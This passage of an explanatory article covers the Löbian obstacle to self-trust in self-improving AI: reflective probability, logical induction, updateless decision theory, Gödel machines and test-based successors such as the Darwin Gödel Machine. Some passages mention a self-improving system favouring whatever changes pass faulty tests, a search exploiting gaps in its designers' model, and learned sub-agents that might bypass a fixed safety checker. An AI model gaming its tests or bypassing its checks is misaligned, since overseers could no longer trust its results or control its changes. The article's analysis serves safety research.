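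Christiano and his co-authors used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a suitable ℙ exists. For each candidate function, they collect all the functions that give probability 1 to every true interval statement about the candidate. A function satisfies the reflection principle if it belongs to its own collection. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a function exists, provided that every collection is nonempty and contains every mixture of its members. The theorem also requires that when a sequence of candidates and a sequence of members of their collections both converge, the limit of the members belongs to the limit candidate's collection.

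The proof does not give a way to calculate ℙ, and no program could calculate it. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* points out that a computable probability function can never fully respect first-order logic, the logic in which PA and ZFC are written.

The system also cannot be certain that it satisfies its own reflection principle. If it were certain of the principle and of the laws of probability, it could carry out the three steps above and conclude that P(G) is exactly 0.3. It would then be certain that G is false, which contradicts the 30% probability it gives G. This resembles the second theorem, since the system has a desirable property that it cannot fully affirm.

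In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore develops an alternative account in which some self-referential sentences have only a range of probabilities. She argues that principles about an agent's knowledge of its own probabilities become consistent if we state them with a truth predicate.

### Where Löb's proof stops

In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from this observation. A probabilistic version of the theorem might state that if a system proves "if φ has a probability of at least 90%, then φ", it proves φ. Armstrong's counterexample takes φ to be a contradiction, such as "0 = 1". The system proves that 0 is not equal to 1, and it can prove that this has a probability above 10%. Since the probabilities of a statement and its negation add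 up to 1, it can also prove that "0 = 1" has a probability below 90%. The system therefore proves the conditional, because its condition is false, without proving that 0 = 1.

An ordinary system T cannot take the corresponding step. T proves that 0 is not equal to 1 and that this is provable, but it cannot prove that "0 = 1" is unprovable, because that statement is Con(T). The probabilistic system takes the laws of probability as axioms, and these laws rule out high confidence in both a statement and its negation. This provides a kind of consistency that T cannot prove about its own proofs. Someone would still have to show that the probabilities a real program computes obey the laws.

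*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) identifies the step at which Löb's proof breaks down in Christiano's system. The argument uses a strong form of self-trust, which is the reflection principle in reverse: if the system gives any positive probability to "P(φ) is at least a", then ℙ(φ) really is at least a. For any statement φ, let S be a sentence equivalent to "if P(S) > 0, then P(φ) = 1".

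1. Suppose ℙ(S) > 0. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that P(S) > 0.
2. S and "P(S) > 0" together imply that P(φ) = 1. So the system gives a positive probability to "P(φ) = 1".
3. By the reversed principle, ℙ(φ) is 1.

We have shown that if ℙ(S) > 0, then ℙ(φ) = 1, which is what S states. In the ordinary proof, T has proved S by this point, and φ follows two lines later. Here S is true of the actual probabilities, but the system cannot verify this, because S depends on whether one probability is exactly 0 and another is exactly 1. If ℙ(φ) < 1, the system assigns S probability 0 even though S is true.

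Enough self-trust remains for the procrastination paradox to arise. Benja Fallenstein found that an agent using Christiano's system can put off pressing the button forever. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* derives a similar result in a simpler setting, where agents consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each agent must press the button if it assigns a probability below 1 to a later agent pressing it. Otherwise, it may press the button or not.

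Suppose the probability that agent 5 or a later agent presses the button were below 1. The probability that some agent after agent 5 presses it would then also be below 1, so agent 5 would have to press it. That would make the first probability 1, which is a contradiction. The same holds for every agent, so the oracle must assign probability 1 to someone pressing the button at or after each agent's turn. These probabilities are consistent even if no agent ever presses it.

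### Prices for mathematical statements

A usable system needs probabilities that a program can calculate. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, proposes an algorithm whose probabilities improve the longer it runs, and describes it as a market. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of theorems of T, and the algorithm sets prices between 0 and 1 dollar for shares in a finite number of sentences. A share pays 1 dollar if its sentence is true. The price of φ on day n, written ℙₙ(φ), is the algorithm's probability for φ on that day.

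The traders in this market are programs that decide what to buy and sell on day n in time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. We calculate both over every assignment of truth values that the theorems listed so far do not rule out. A logical inductor is an algorithm that no such trader can exploit.

Garrabrant and his colleagues show that a logical inductor exists. For any single trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. Their algorithm combines the traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and sets prices that the supertrader cannot exploit for profit.

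*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the prices must reflect any pattern an efficient method can find, since a trader could otherwise use the pattern to make money. For instance, if no efficient method can predict the later digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

The same reasoning leads to confidence in consistency. Let f be any computable function, such as 2ⁿ, and let Cₙ be the statement that no proof in T of at most f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction. If T is consistent, the price of Cₙ on day n approaches 1 dollar as n grows. Suppose it were below 99 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share on such a day and would eventually be paid 1 dollar, because Cₙ can be proved in T by checking finitely many texts. The trader would gain at least a cent each time and could repeat this forever, never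 risking more than a dollar. The prices are set so that no trader can do this, so the price of Cₙ gets close to 1 dollar long before anyone could check all the texts.

A parent with a logical inductor could therefore approve the successor in the register example once it was at least 98% confident that no proof short enough for the successor to read reaches a contradiction. But the theorem describes only what happens eventually, so the designers cannot use it to work out on which day the parent will reach 98%.

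This confidence is also only about consistency. A logical inductor based on PA becomes just as confident that no proof within a given length limit reaches a contradiction in any other consistent system with a proof checker, including ZFC and the unsound system T*. An inductor based on T* gives a probability approaching 1 to T having no contradiction within each length limit, but also to T having a contradiction at some length, because T* includes that claim as an axiom.

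### The probability of Con(PA)

If the inductor is based on PA, the price of the full statement Con(PA) settles strictly between 0 and 1 dollar, at a value that depends on the details of the algorithm. The price cannot approach 0, because a trader could then buy one share when it first fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on, spending less than a dollar in total. PA never refutes Con(PA), so it would remain possible that all these shares will pay, and the trader's possible winnings would grow without limit. The price cannot approach 1 either, because PA does not prove Con(PA), and a trader could exploit such a price by buying shares in ¬Con(PA).

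None of this contradicts Gödel's theorem. For any fixed length, PA proves that no PA proof up to that length reaches a contradiction, and the inductor only predicts these results before anyone has calculated them. PA does not prove the general statement that no proof of any length reaches a contradiction, and the inductor does not become certain of it. People prove these facts about the inductor from outside it, assuming that PA is consistent.

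### Trust in later probabilities

*Logical Induction* also contains a theorem about self-trust, which comes closer to what a parent needs. Let m be a day later than n that a program can calculate from n, such as 2ⁿ. Roughly, the theorem is:

ℙₙ(φ, given that ℙₘ(φ) > p) ≳ p.

The symbol ≳ means that the left side is at least as large as the right, except for a possible shortfall that shrinks to zero as n grows. The sentence φ can change each day, as long as an efficient program can generate the sequence of sentences. For example, if the inductor learned that it would later be more than 99% confident that an action is safe, it would now be at least about 99% confident. This resembles the soundness schema, with "I will later believe φ" in place of "T proves φ".

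The exact theorem uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one, which matters for sentences such as "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 30 cents". Its price approaches 30 cents. A trader who could react to the slightest difference from 30 cents could always tell whether the sentence was true, but the rules require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. The inductor's estimates of its own prices are therefore always slightly imprecise, much as in Christiano's system.

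High confidence protects less well than proof over many rewrites, because small risks accumulate. Designers could require more confidence each time, but the theorem does not quantify how far that confidence falls short of certainty at any given time.

### Agents that do not want to change themselves

Logical induction concerns beliefs, but a self-improving agent must also choose actions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study when agents that maximise expected utility would want to modify themselves. They say that one stage of an agent trusts another if the first does not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. Trust of this kind is easier to establish than the trust required by the suggester-verifier agent, which rejects its successor unless it can prove that the successor is good. Under their definition, the agent leaves its later self unchanged unless it sees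 some advantage in changing it.

Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth 45 dollars on average. An agent that reconsiders after seeing heads will refuse to pay, so before the toss it would rewrite itself to pay if it could. A UDT agent pays without being rewritten, because it evaluates every action with the probabilities it started with.

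UDT 1.1, one of Dai's two versions of updateless decision theory, chooses a complete policy, which fixes an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues show that it never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification if a policy's usefulness depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Any such policy has the same outward effects as some policy without self-modification, so the two are equally good. But the agent has already made every choice in a single calculation, so no stage has to trust another. A parent system cannot choose all of its successor's actions in advance if the successor is more intelligent.

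A UDT 1.0 agent chooses one action at a time, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere, so its choices can fail to coordinate. For example, suppose an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions, with no memory of its first choice. It receives 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 dollars for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it will press red on the other occasion, pressing red has the higher expected value, so it can end up with 5 dollars instead of 10. It would then want to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

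One simple theorem for UDT 1.0 excludes such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent rates each action in that policy at least as highly as the action it would take itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because it assumes that the agent already considers its own decisions good. Their main theorem starts from five assumptions that are more specific.

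| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each modification forces one ordinary action, in response to one other observation |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing an action is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it when the later self takes it anyway |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects a later choice made by maximising to be worth at least as much as the best specific choice it could name |
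| Action Coordination | The action that looks best by itself is also part of the best combination of actions |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, without having to know which actions will result |

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Suppose the agent considers a modification that would force a later action b.

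1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the modification is worth as much as a harmless imitation of it, combined with the later self choosing b anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and any action later.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can get at least that much by taking the best ordinary action now and having the later self choose its part of the best combination, whatever that turns out to be.
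4. By Action Coordination, the later self would choose the same action by considering its own decision alone.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is certain that the later self will do this. So the best ordinary action is already worth at least as much as the modification.

Faith in Joint Argmax serves the same role as the soundness schema did for the suggester-verifier agent. It lets the parent infer "the choice will be good" from "my later self will choose by a good method", because it excludes doubt about whether the later calculation will select the best action. Suppose an agent without this assumption assigns expected utility 0.9 to a later action A and 0.4 to B, but gives only a 50% chance to its later calculation selecting A. If the uncertainty about the calculation doesn't affect these values, leaving the choice to the later self has expected utility 0.65, so the agent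 would rather force A now.

Demski and colleagues consider the assumption rather strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Even if the agent has not predicted its later action, it must estimate the action's value as well as if it had. An agent that overestimates its later choices also satisfies the assumption, so although the theorem shows that such an agent has no motive to change itself, its designers need separate evidence that its confidence is justified.

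The theorem also covers only modifications that force a single action, whereas a new proof checker could affect an unlimited number of later decisions. Demski and colleagues expect that future theorems can relax this limit, but probably not remove it for agents that learn from experience. Such an agent never finishes observing the consequences of a permanent change, so it cannot learn from them how good the change is.

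### What an acting agent still lacks

The proof uses expected values inside other expected values, so it needs probabilities that can refer to themselves. Demski and colleagues suggest Christiano's system as one way to make this rigorous, but no program can compute its probabilities. Logical induction is computable and handles self-reference, but it does not yet support a suitable version of updateless decision theory (UDT).

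Part of the problem is that UDT relies on the agent's initial probabilities, and a logical inductor's first prices can be almost anything. The agent needs a way to benefit from later calculations without losing the advantages of commitment. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the coin problem where the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them and pay when the estimated chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues want agents to treat the results of their own calculations the same way, but do not yet know how to define an "observation" that consists of having thought for longer.

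One option is to treat the agent's entire state of belief as its observation. UDT then requires a probability for each possible future state. But a sentence that lists all of an inductor's prices is far longer than any sentence the inductor has priced. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for these long sentences. Under his rules, each day's change in prices is an ordinary update on new evidence, but an inductor can still assign probability 1 to tomorrow's prices being the same as today's.

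Choosing between actions adds another difficulty. Suppose an agent can take 5 dollars or 10 dollars and is certain that it will take the 5. It then assigns probability 0 to taking the 10, so the laws of probability don't limit what it expects to happen if it takes the 10. It may expect to receive nothing, which would lead it to take the 5, as it predicted.

In 2023 Martín Soto and Demski added conditions to logical induction that let them define a version of UDT. Demski and colleagues concede that this version "is not a very good one", and it did not lead to a tiling theorem. They now conjecture that UDT 1.0 would tile if the inductor's beliefs about long sentences followed a few more rules. Under one such rule, an agent that believes a general statement must believe its instances to the same degree, even when an instance is too long for the inductor to have assigned it a probability.

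## Do Gödel machines and the programs named after them escape the limit?

Ten years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) claims that each rewrite is the best one available to the machine. The machine may replace any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, so the second theorem ought to affect it directly. Several recent programs use the name but accept changes based on test results.

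### How the Gödel machine works

The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. One is a problem solver, which chooses actions and can be any existing learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for better software. Both are meant to maximize a utility function u, usually the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life.

The searcher works in a formal system, A. Besides the usual axioms for arithmetic and probability, A has axioms that describe:

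- how each hardware operation changes the machine's memory
- the rewards, and the costs of computing and acting
- what the designers know about the environment, possibly only as probabilities
- the initial contents of the memory, including the machine's own code
- the utility function

The searcher finds proofs by running small programs called proof techniques. A technique builds a proof line by line with a few fixed instructions, such as "add this axiom" and "apply this rule to these two lines", so it cannot insert an invalid step. One instruction copies the current contents of part of the memory into the proof as an established fact, which lets the machine use its observations.

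Each technique gets a share of the time equal to its assigned probability, and longer techniques have lower probabilities. If some technique would find a proof in n steps, the searcher finds one in at most a constant multiple of n steps. For a technique of 30 instructions, each chosen from ten possibilities, that constant could be about 10³⁰, because the technique's probability might be 10⁻³⁰.

The technique also writes a candidate program that would carry out the rewrite. Before the machine runs the candidate, it must prove a target theorem of the form

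u(switch to the candidate at time t) > u(continue at time t).

Continuing means keeping the current software, which goes on searching for other rewrites. Once the machine has a proof, it checks that time t has not passed, waits until t and transfers control to the candidate. The candidate can overwrite everything except the clock and the incoming data.

### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's main theorem assumes that the utility function can be written in A and that A is consistent. It states that if the machine rewrites itself because it has proved the target theorem, then switching has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another candidate.

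The proof is short. The value of continuing already includes every rewrite that the searcher would find later. A candidate that is better than continuing is therefore better than waiting for any of those rewrites, so the machine will not accept a small improvement that prevents a larger one.

In this theorem, a candidate is "globally optimal" only relative to what this particular searcher would otherwise do in the time it has left. If the searcher would never find anything else, any improvement on the initial problem solver counts as globally optimal.

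Assuming consistency is also not enough in general, because a consistent but unsound system such as T* could prove a false target theorem and lead the machine to make a harmful rewrite. Consistency is enough if the machine's life has a known, finite length and a program could calculate both utilities from the axioms. A could then refute any false target theorem by calculation, so A would be inconsistent if it also proved one. Even then, the axioms about the hardware and the environment must be true, and logic alone cannot establish that they are.

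### Can the machine replace its axioms or its searcher?

A Gödel machine can rewrite both its axioms and its proof searcher. Schmidhuber suggests that it might add theorems it has derived to its axioms, or replace axioms with them, which would shorten later proofs. It could also change the order in which it tries proofs, or delete the searcher if the best policy is to repeat one simple action forever. It can change its utility function too, but only if the change is an improvement according to the old function.

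Adding derived theorems as axioms is a faithful rewrite, so the machine can still prove only what it could prove before. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues object in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) that the machine therefore never gets beyond the consequences of its initial axioms. The hardware allows the machine to install a stronger system such as A + Con(A), but the machine would first have to prove in A that doing so raises its utility.

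Schmidhuber also considers what prevents a later rewrite from being destructive. He answers that the machine makes the first rewrite only after proving it useful, taking into account all the later rewrites that the first one makes possible. This is correct, but the proof then has to cover the decisions of future searchers, which is where Löb's theorem applies.

Schmidhuber accepts that even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine "must ignore those self-improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove". *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) keeps this restriction and concludes that "even ultimate cognition has limits of the Gödelian kind". In the 2003 paper, he argues that this limit should not worry anyone, because humans cannot do much either if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness.

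The comparison with humans slightly understates what the designers can do. If they trust A, they can approve a second machine with the same axioms, which the first machine cannot do.

### Fallenstein and Soares's objection

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine runs into the Löbian obstacle. They treat it as a suggester-verifier agent whose default action is to remain a machine of the same kind. It therefore cannot approve another Gödel machine with the same axioms.

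The default of continuing causes a further difficulty because it also leaves a Gödel machine running. If A were inconsistent, that machine could accept a proof in favour of any rewrite, and it might happen to accept the best one possible. The current machine cannot rule this out because it cannot prove that A is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it cannot prove any action strictly better than the default.

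This conclusion is too broad because it leaves out the effect of delay. Their model has one large time step per decision, while a Gödel machine loses time with every operation. Some rewrites are better than anything the current searcher could find later, whether or not its later proofs are sound.

### A rewrite that goes through

Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment where pressing a lever repeatedly earns the maximum reward, while the machine's initial problem solver is still busy with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. Suppose the lever pays 1 unit per step and the machine has 1,000,000 steps left. The candidate deletes all the other software and presses the lever until the end. The machine can reason as follows:

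1. The candidate takes 10 steps to start and then earns 1 unit per step, so switching yields 999,990 units.
2. If the machine continues, it earns nothing until the set-up phase ends, at least 1,000 steps from now, or until a new rewrite interrupts it.
3. A new rewrite needs a new proof, and building and checking one takes at least 50 steps.
4. Continuing therefore earns nothing for at least 50 steps and at most 1 unit per step after that, so it yields at most 999,950 units.

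Switching is better, and the proof does not use the soundness schema. Step 4 covers every rewrite the searcher might make later, including any it makes because A is inconsistent, and none of them can recover the lost steps.

This machine no longer improves itself, but a Gödel machine can sometimes also justify a rewrite that keeps the searcher. Suppose a new routine does the searcher's work in half the time, and the machine gives the time saved to the problem solver. If the searcher keeps to its old schedule, the old and new versions find the same proofs at the same moments and make the same later rewrites. The machine may then prove that the new version earns more before the next rewrite and does equally well afterwards. Any unsound proof would harm both versions equally, so uncertainty about A doesn't affect the comparison. The requirement that both versions find the same proofs is strict,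 though, because a proof about the machine's own code may no longer apply once the code has changed.

### A rewrite that stalls

Now suppose the machine uses the same routine to search twice as fast. The old version would have found its next acceptable proof after 2,000 steps, and the new version finds it after 1,000. The machine therefore runs with the resulting rewrite for 1,000 extra steps, whether the rewrite is good or harmful.

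The machine can prove from its code that it will make a rewrite only if A proves the corresponding target theorem. To conclude that making the rewrite sooner is better, it also needs the statement "if A proves this target theorem, then the theorem is true" for every target theorem that the searcher might reach. By Löb's theorem, A proves such a statement only if it proves the target theorem. The machine has not yet found those proofs, which is why a faster search would be useful.

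Schmidhuber suggests that almost exactly this rewrite may be easy to justify, because doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher would surely be worth the short time the change takes. He does not write out the proof. If the speed-up leads to earlier rewrites, the natural proof needs the missing statement about soundness.

A limited lifetime weakens the obstacle, because the machine then only has to rely on proofs up to a fixed length, which a system such as PA can prove sound. But finding that soundness proof might take more time than the faster search would save.

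### Attempts to build one

Schmidhuber left open which useful theorems the designers of a practical machine should supply as axioms so that the searcher would not have to prove them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites his design and a 2012 paper by Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber. It reports that a feasible implementation "remained elusive" until powerful agents based on language models appeared. The best-known of these agents use tests instead of proofs.

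This is mainly because nobody has axioms from which to derive whether a change will help, not because of Löb's theorem. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads, writes and runs code. Whether the tool helps depends on how the model was trained and on the task. A tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another, but anyone can try it out and see whether it helps.

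Schmidhuber himself used tests before he designed the Gödel machine. In the 1990s he and his colleagues built learning programs that modified themselves and undid any modification that did not lead to faster gains in reward.

### Three programs that replace the proof

Besides the Darwin Gödel Machine, two other programs are also named after Gödel machines. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, ICLR 2026) proposes a different way of choosing which agents to develop further. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires a statistical test before each change.

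| System | What it rewrites | What stays fixed | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Any of its software | The clock and the incoming data | It proves that switching is better than continuing |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's tools, instructions and workflow | The language model, the tests and the search procedure | It keeps every version that can still edit code, and mostly develops those with high scores |
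| Huxley-Gödel Machine | A coding agent's structure and control logic | The language model | It develops versions whose descendants score well |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | A model, its training procedure or its task code | The evaluation, the test and the limit on errors | It adopts a change that passes a statistical test on fresh data |

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, starting with one simple agent. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. It uses the parent's logs from earlier tasks to propose a new feature, which the parent then writes into its own code. The resulting agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

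Keeping weaker agents sometimes helps. In one experiment, two ancestors of the best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. The system did worse when it kept only the latest agent, and also when the initial agent made all the modifications.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming tasks. On a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the same agent scored 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent.

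Part of the drop from 38.0% to 30.7% is probably due to selection. If a system generates 80 agents and picks the one with the highest score on 50 tasks, that score is probably partly luck. When a test is used to choose between rewrites, the chosen one's score tends to be higher than its real ability warrants, and the effect grows as the system tries more candidates.

The improvement still carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model used during the search with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the initial agent. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its development. The changes included an editing tool that could replace individual pieces of text instead of whole files, and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and choosing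 between them.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Wang and colleagues found that an agent can solve many tasks while the modified versions descended from it do poorly. They therefore estimate an agent's potential by combining its descendants' scores. They call this group the agent's clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

This is closer to Schmidhuber's target theorem, which also takes later rewrites into account. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a program with access to every agent's true potential could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The real program can only estimate this potential from the descendants it has tested, without proof that the estimates are right.

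*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. This does not show that it is better than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which scored 50.0% with a different language model and different tasks. Even if the 60 tasks were a random sample, the margin of error would be about ±12.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues do report that the Huxley-Gödel Machine outperformed earlier methods while using less processor time. With GPT-5 as its language model, their best agent also matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, another benchmark.

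*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) points out that both papers report gains at the end of a run, and that these gains do not show whether any single edit fixed the failure that prompted it. A proof of the target theorem, by contrast, would justify a specific rewrite.

### A flawed benchmark

Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that all its tasks were solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, whose page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports the audit, now rates the benchmark as flawed.

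The audit makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, but the improvement from 20.0% to 50.0% is more robust. The language model stayed the same throughout, so anything it had memorised in training was available to the initial agent too. A faulty test is a more serious problem for a system that improves itself, because the system will favour whatever changes help it pass. A Gödel machine with a badly chosen utility function would have the same problem, since its proofs concern only that function.

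### What a statistical certificate guarantees

Wu and colleagues try to limit the role of luck. Their system tests each candidate in five steps:

1. Propose a change and, if useful, try it on development data.
2. Freeze the candidate, the current version and the rules of the test.
3. Set aside part of a lifetime error budget for this attempt.
4. Compare the two versions on newly sampled data.
5. Adopt the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for the amount set aside.

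Suppose the designers accept a 5% risk that the system ever adopts a change that is not an improvement. They can allow the kth test an error probability of 5% / (k(k + 1)), which gives 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. These probabilities never add up to more than 5%, so the total risk stays within that limit however many rewrites the system tests, provided that each test is valid given everything that came before it.

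In one experiment, the system tuned a method for calculating integrals. It could choose between seven settings and had to keep the error on 36 problems within a set tolerance. When it accepted changes after a quick check of eight comparisons, 76.50% of 2,000 runs included at least one change that was not an improvement. With certificates, no run included such a change. However, certificates raised the final success rate only from 75.82% to 77.66% and needed about 8.9 times as many comparisons. Giving every test the same 5% error probability also produced no errors, with fewer comparisons than the certificates needed.

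Wu and colleagues also applied the method to an image classifier trained on ImageNet-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories. In 25,000 test draws, the first candidate was correct on 3,941 that the current version got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the current version got right. The system adopted it, and accuracy on separate images rose from 65.36% to 77.35%. The second candidate had looked slightly better on the development data, but in testing it beat the current version on 401 draws and lost on 405, so the system rejected it. Two attempts are too few to show that the error rate holds over a long series of rewrites. The paper also revises an earlier reported gain of 5.51 percentage points on another set of images, which came from a different baseline. A matched comparison gives a gain of 1.54 points.

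Certifying a small improvement can take many comparisons. With one simple test that Wu and colleagues analyse, detecting a gain of one percentage point with 90% probability takes up to about 236,000 comparisons on the first attempt, 370,000 on the tenth and 500,000 on the hundredth. The certificate also covers only the score that the designers chose. Unlike a proof of the target theorem, it does not compare the machine's whole future after the change with its future without it.

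Löb's theorem does not affect these certificates, because the system never has to approve a new version of its own test. Wu and colleagues keep the evaluation, the test and the error budget in a protected layer that no candidate can change, and note that replacing it would need a separate argument. The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses a fixed procedure to test and select agents. Schmidhuber wanted the machine to be able to rewrite the part that decides which rewrites to accept, and both systems avoid the limit by giving up that ability.

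A fixed error budget can also limit the number of rewrites, much as the ladder of weaker systems does. Suppose the data in any one test can be at most 1,000 times as likely under a real improvement as under no improvement. A real improvement is then at most 1,000 times as likely to pass as a useless change. With a lifetime error budget of 5%, the expected number of accepted changes is at most 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, however long the system runs. Collecting more data in later tests can lift this limit, but the amount of data needed per rewrite keeps growing.

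## How much does the theorem limit self-improving AI?

Programs that rewrite themselves and keep the changes that pass a test already exist, so the second theorem does not prevent self-improvement. People disagree about whether it limits a machine that has to stay reliable through a very long series of rewrites. In their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treated the Löbian obstacle as a sign that nobody yet understands self-trust, since an agent with a perfectly good logic still cannot approve a copy of itself. They did not claim that the obstacle would stop anyone from building a self-improving AI.

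Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, defend work on idealised problems of this kind by comparing it to chess. Nobody can build the full tree of possible games, but a programmer who understands the tree can explain why a practical shortcut works. They want a similar account of reliable reasoning, including reasoning about more intelligent successors. They think even extensive testing is not enough when a mistake could be catastrophic, because a search process may exploit something the designers left out of their model. In a 2002 experiment, Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, and it produced a circuit that used the tracks of its circuit board as a radio, amplifying signals from nearby computers. This is a good argument against relying on simplified tests, but a proof about a simplified circuit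 would not have accounted for the radio either.

### A billion rewrites

In the interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Fallenstein went further and said she expected that a machine that often rewrites itself would need something very much like formal proof. In an online exchange, a graduate student objected that people predict their own and each other's behaviour fairly well without proving their reasoning sound, and he saw no reason why an AI should be different. Fallenstein asked him to imagine a computer emulation of his own brain that tries to become far more intelligent without changing its values. It makes billions of mostly small changes and judges each one by careful human reasoning. She predicted that the emulation would end up broken, end up with different values, or abandon most of the changes because it could not become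 confident enough in them.

Small risks accumulate over many rewrites. To keep the total risk at 1% over a billion changes, each change could carry a risk of only about one in a hundred billion, and nobody has shown that informal judgement is that reliable. But if every change has a proof in the same system, any doubt about that system's soundness counts only once, however many changes there are. Hardware faults and mistakes in describing the environment can still accumulate.

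Other defenders of the research replied to the student that nobody makes billions of successive changes to their own mind, so human success is not evidence about such a series. They added that a person who misjudges one situation makes one bad decision, whereas a machine that misjudges a change to its decision procedure may make bad decisions from then on. The second point assumes that nothing can detect the mistake and restore the old version.

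Fallenstein agreed that Löb's theorem is not an obstacle for ordinary human reasoning, and doubted only that such reasoning could provide enough confidence. The student thought some kind of reasoning closer to human thought than to formal logic could be safe enough, but neither had an example that could settle the question.

The student also argued that the AI can choose rewrites that are easy to verify. Suppose it plans to install a new controller for a heater. It could sort the heater's possible states into a few groups, such as "cold", "warm", "hot" and "overheated", and list every move between groups that the new controller might allow. If no path leads from the starting group to "overheated", the heater will never overheat. This proof covers only the new controller, so it does not need the soundness schema.

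Fallenstein replied that this works only when the parent understands the successor in detail. The millionth AI in a line may rely on principles that the first does not understand, so the first must use the general argument that its successors' proofs will be correct. That argument does need the soundness schema.

Whether the obstacle applies to a given rewrite depends on what the machine has to prove. Another participant described a robot arm that bakes cakes in a box with a dangerous button, and a safety module that vetoes any plan that might press the button. Suppose the robot proposes to replace its own slow sorting routine with a faster one. If the module only has to show that the new program will behave like the old one, it can prove that both routines return the same lists and that the time saved makes no difference. If it has to show that the new program will never press the button,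 it must prove that its own future vetoes will be correct, and Löb's theorem applies. The easier standard is enough for many speed-ups, but not for a new planning method meant to behave differently.

### Keeping a fixed top level

Designers could also leave one part of the machine unchanged and let everything below it improve. An unchanging checker that examines every proposal does not have to trust whatever made it. Someone who found the Löbian approach unnecessarily difficult suggested concentrating on such systems, with a fixed learning algorithm general enough to produce a very capable AI.

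A researcher who works on tiling objected that designers who do not understand what a learning algorithm produces cannot rule out that the result contains agents with their own views on self-improvement, which might try to change or bypass the fixed part. This objection is serious, but it concerns security, not Löb's theorem. The theorem matters only if the machine is supposed to replace the top level by itself. Otherwise, people can approve a new top level from outside, as Davis and Myreen did for Milawa's logic using HOL4, though they may be slow and may not understand the machine's proposed design.

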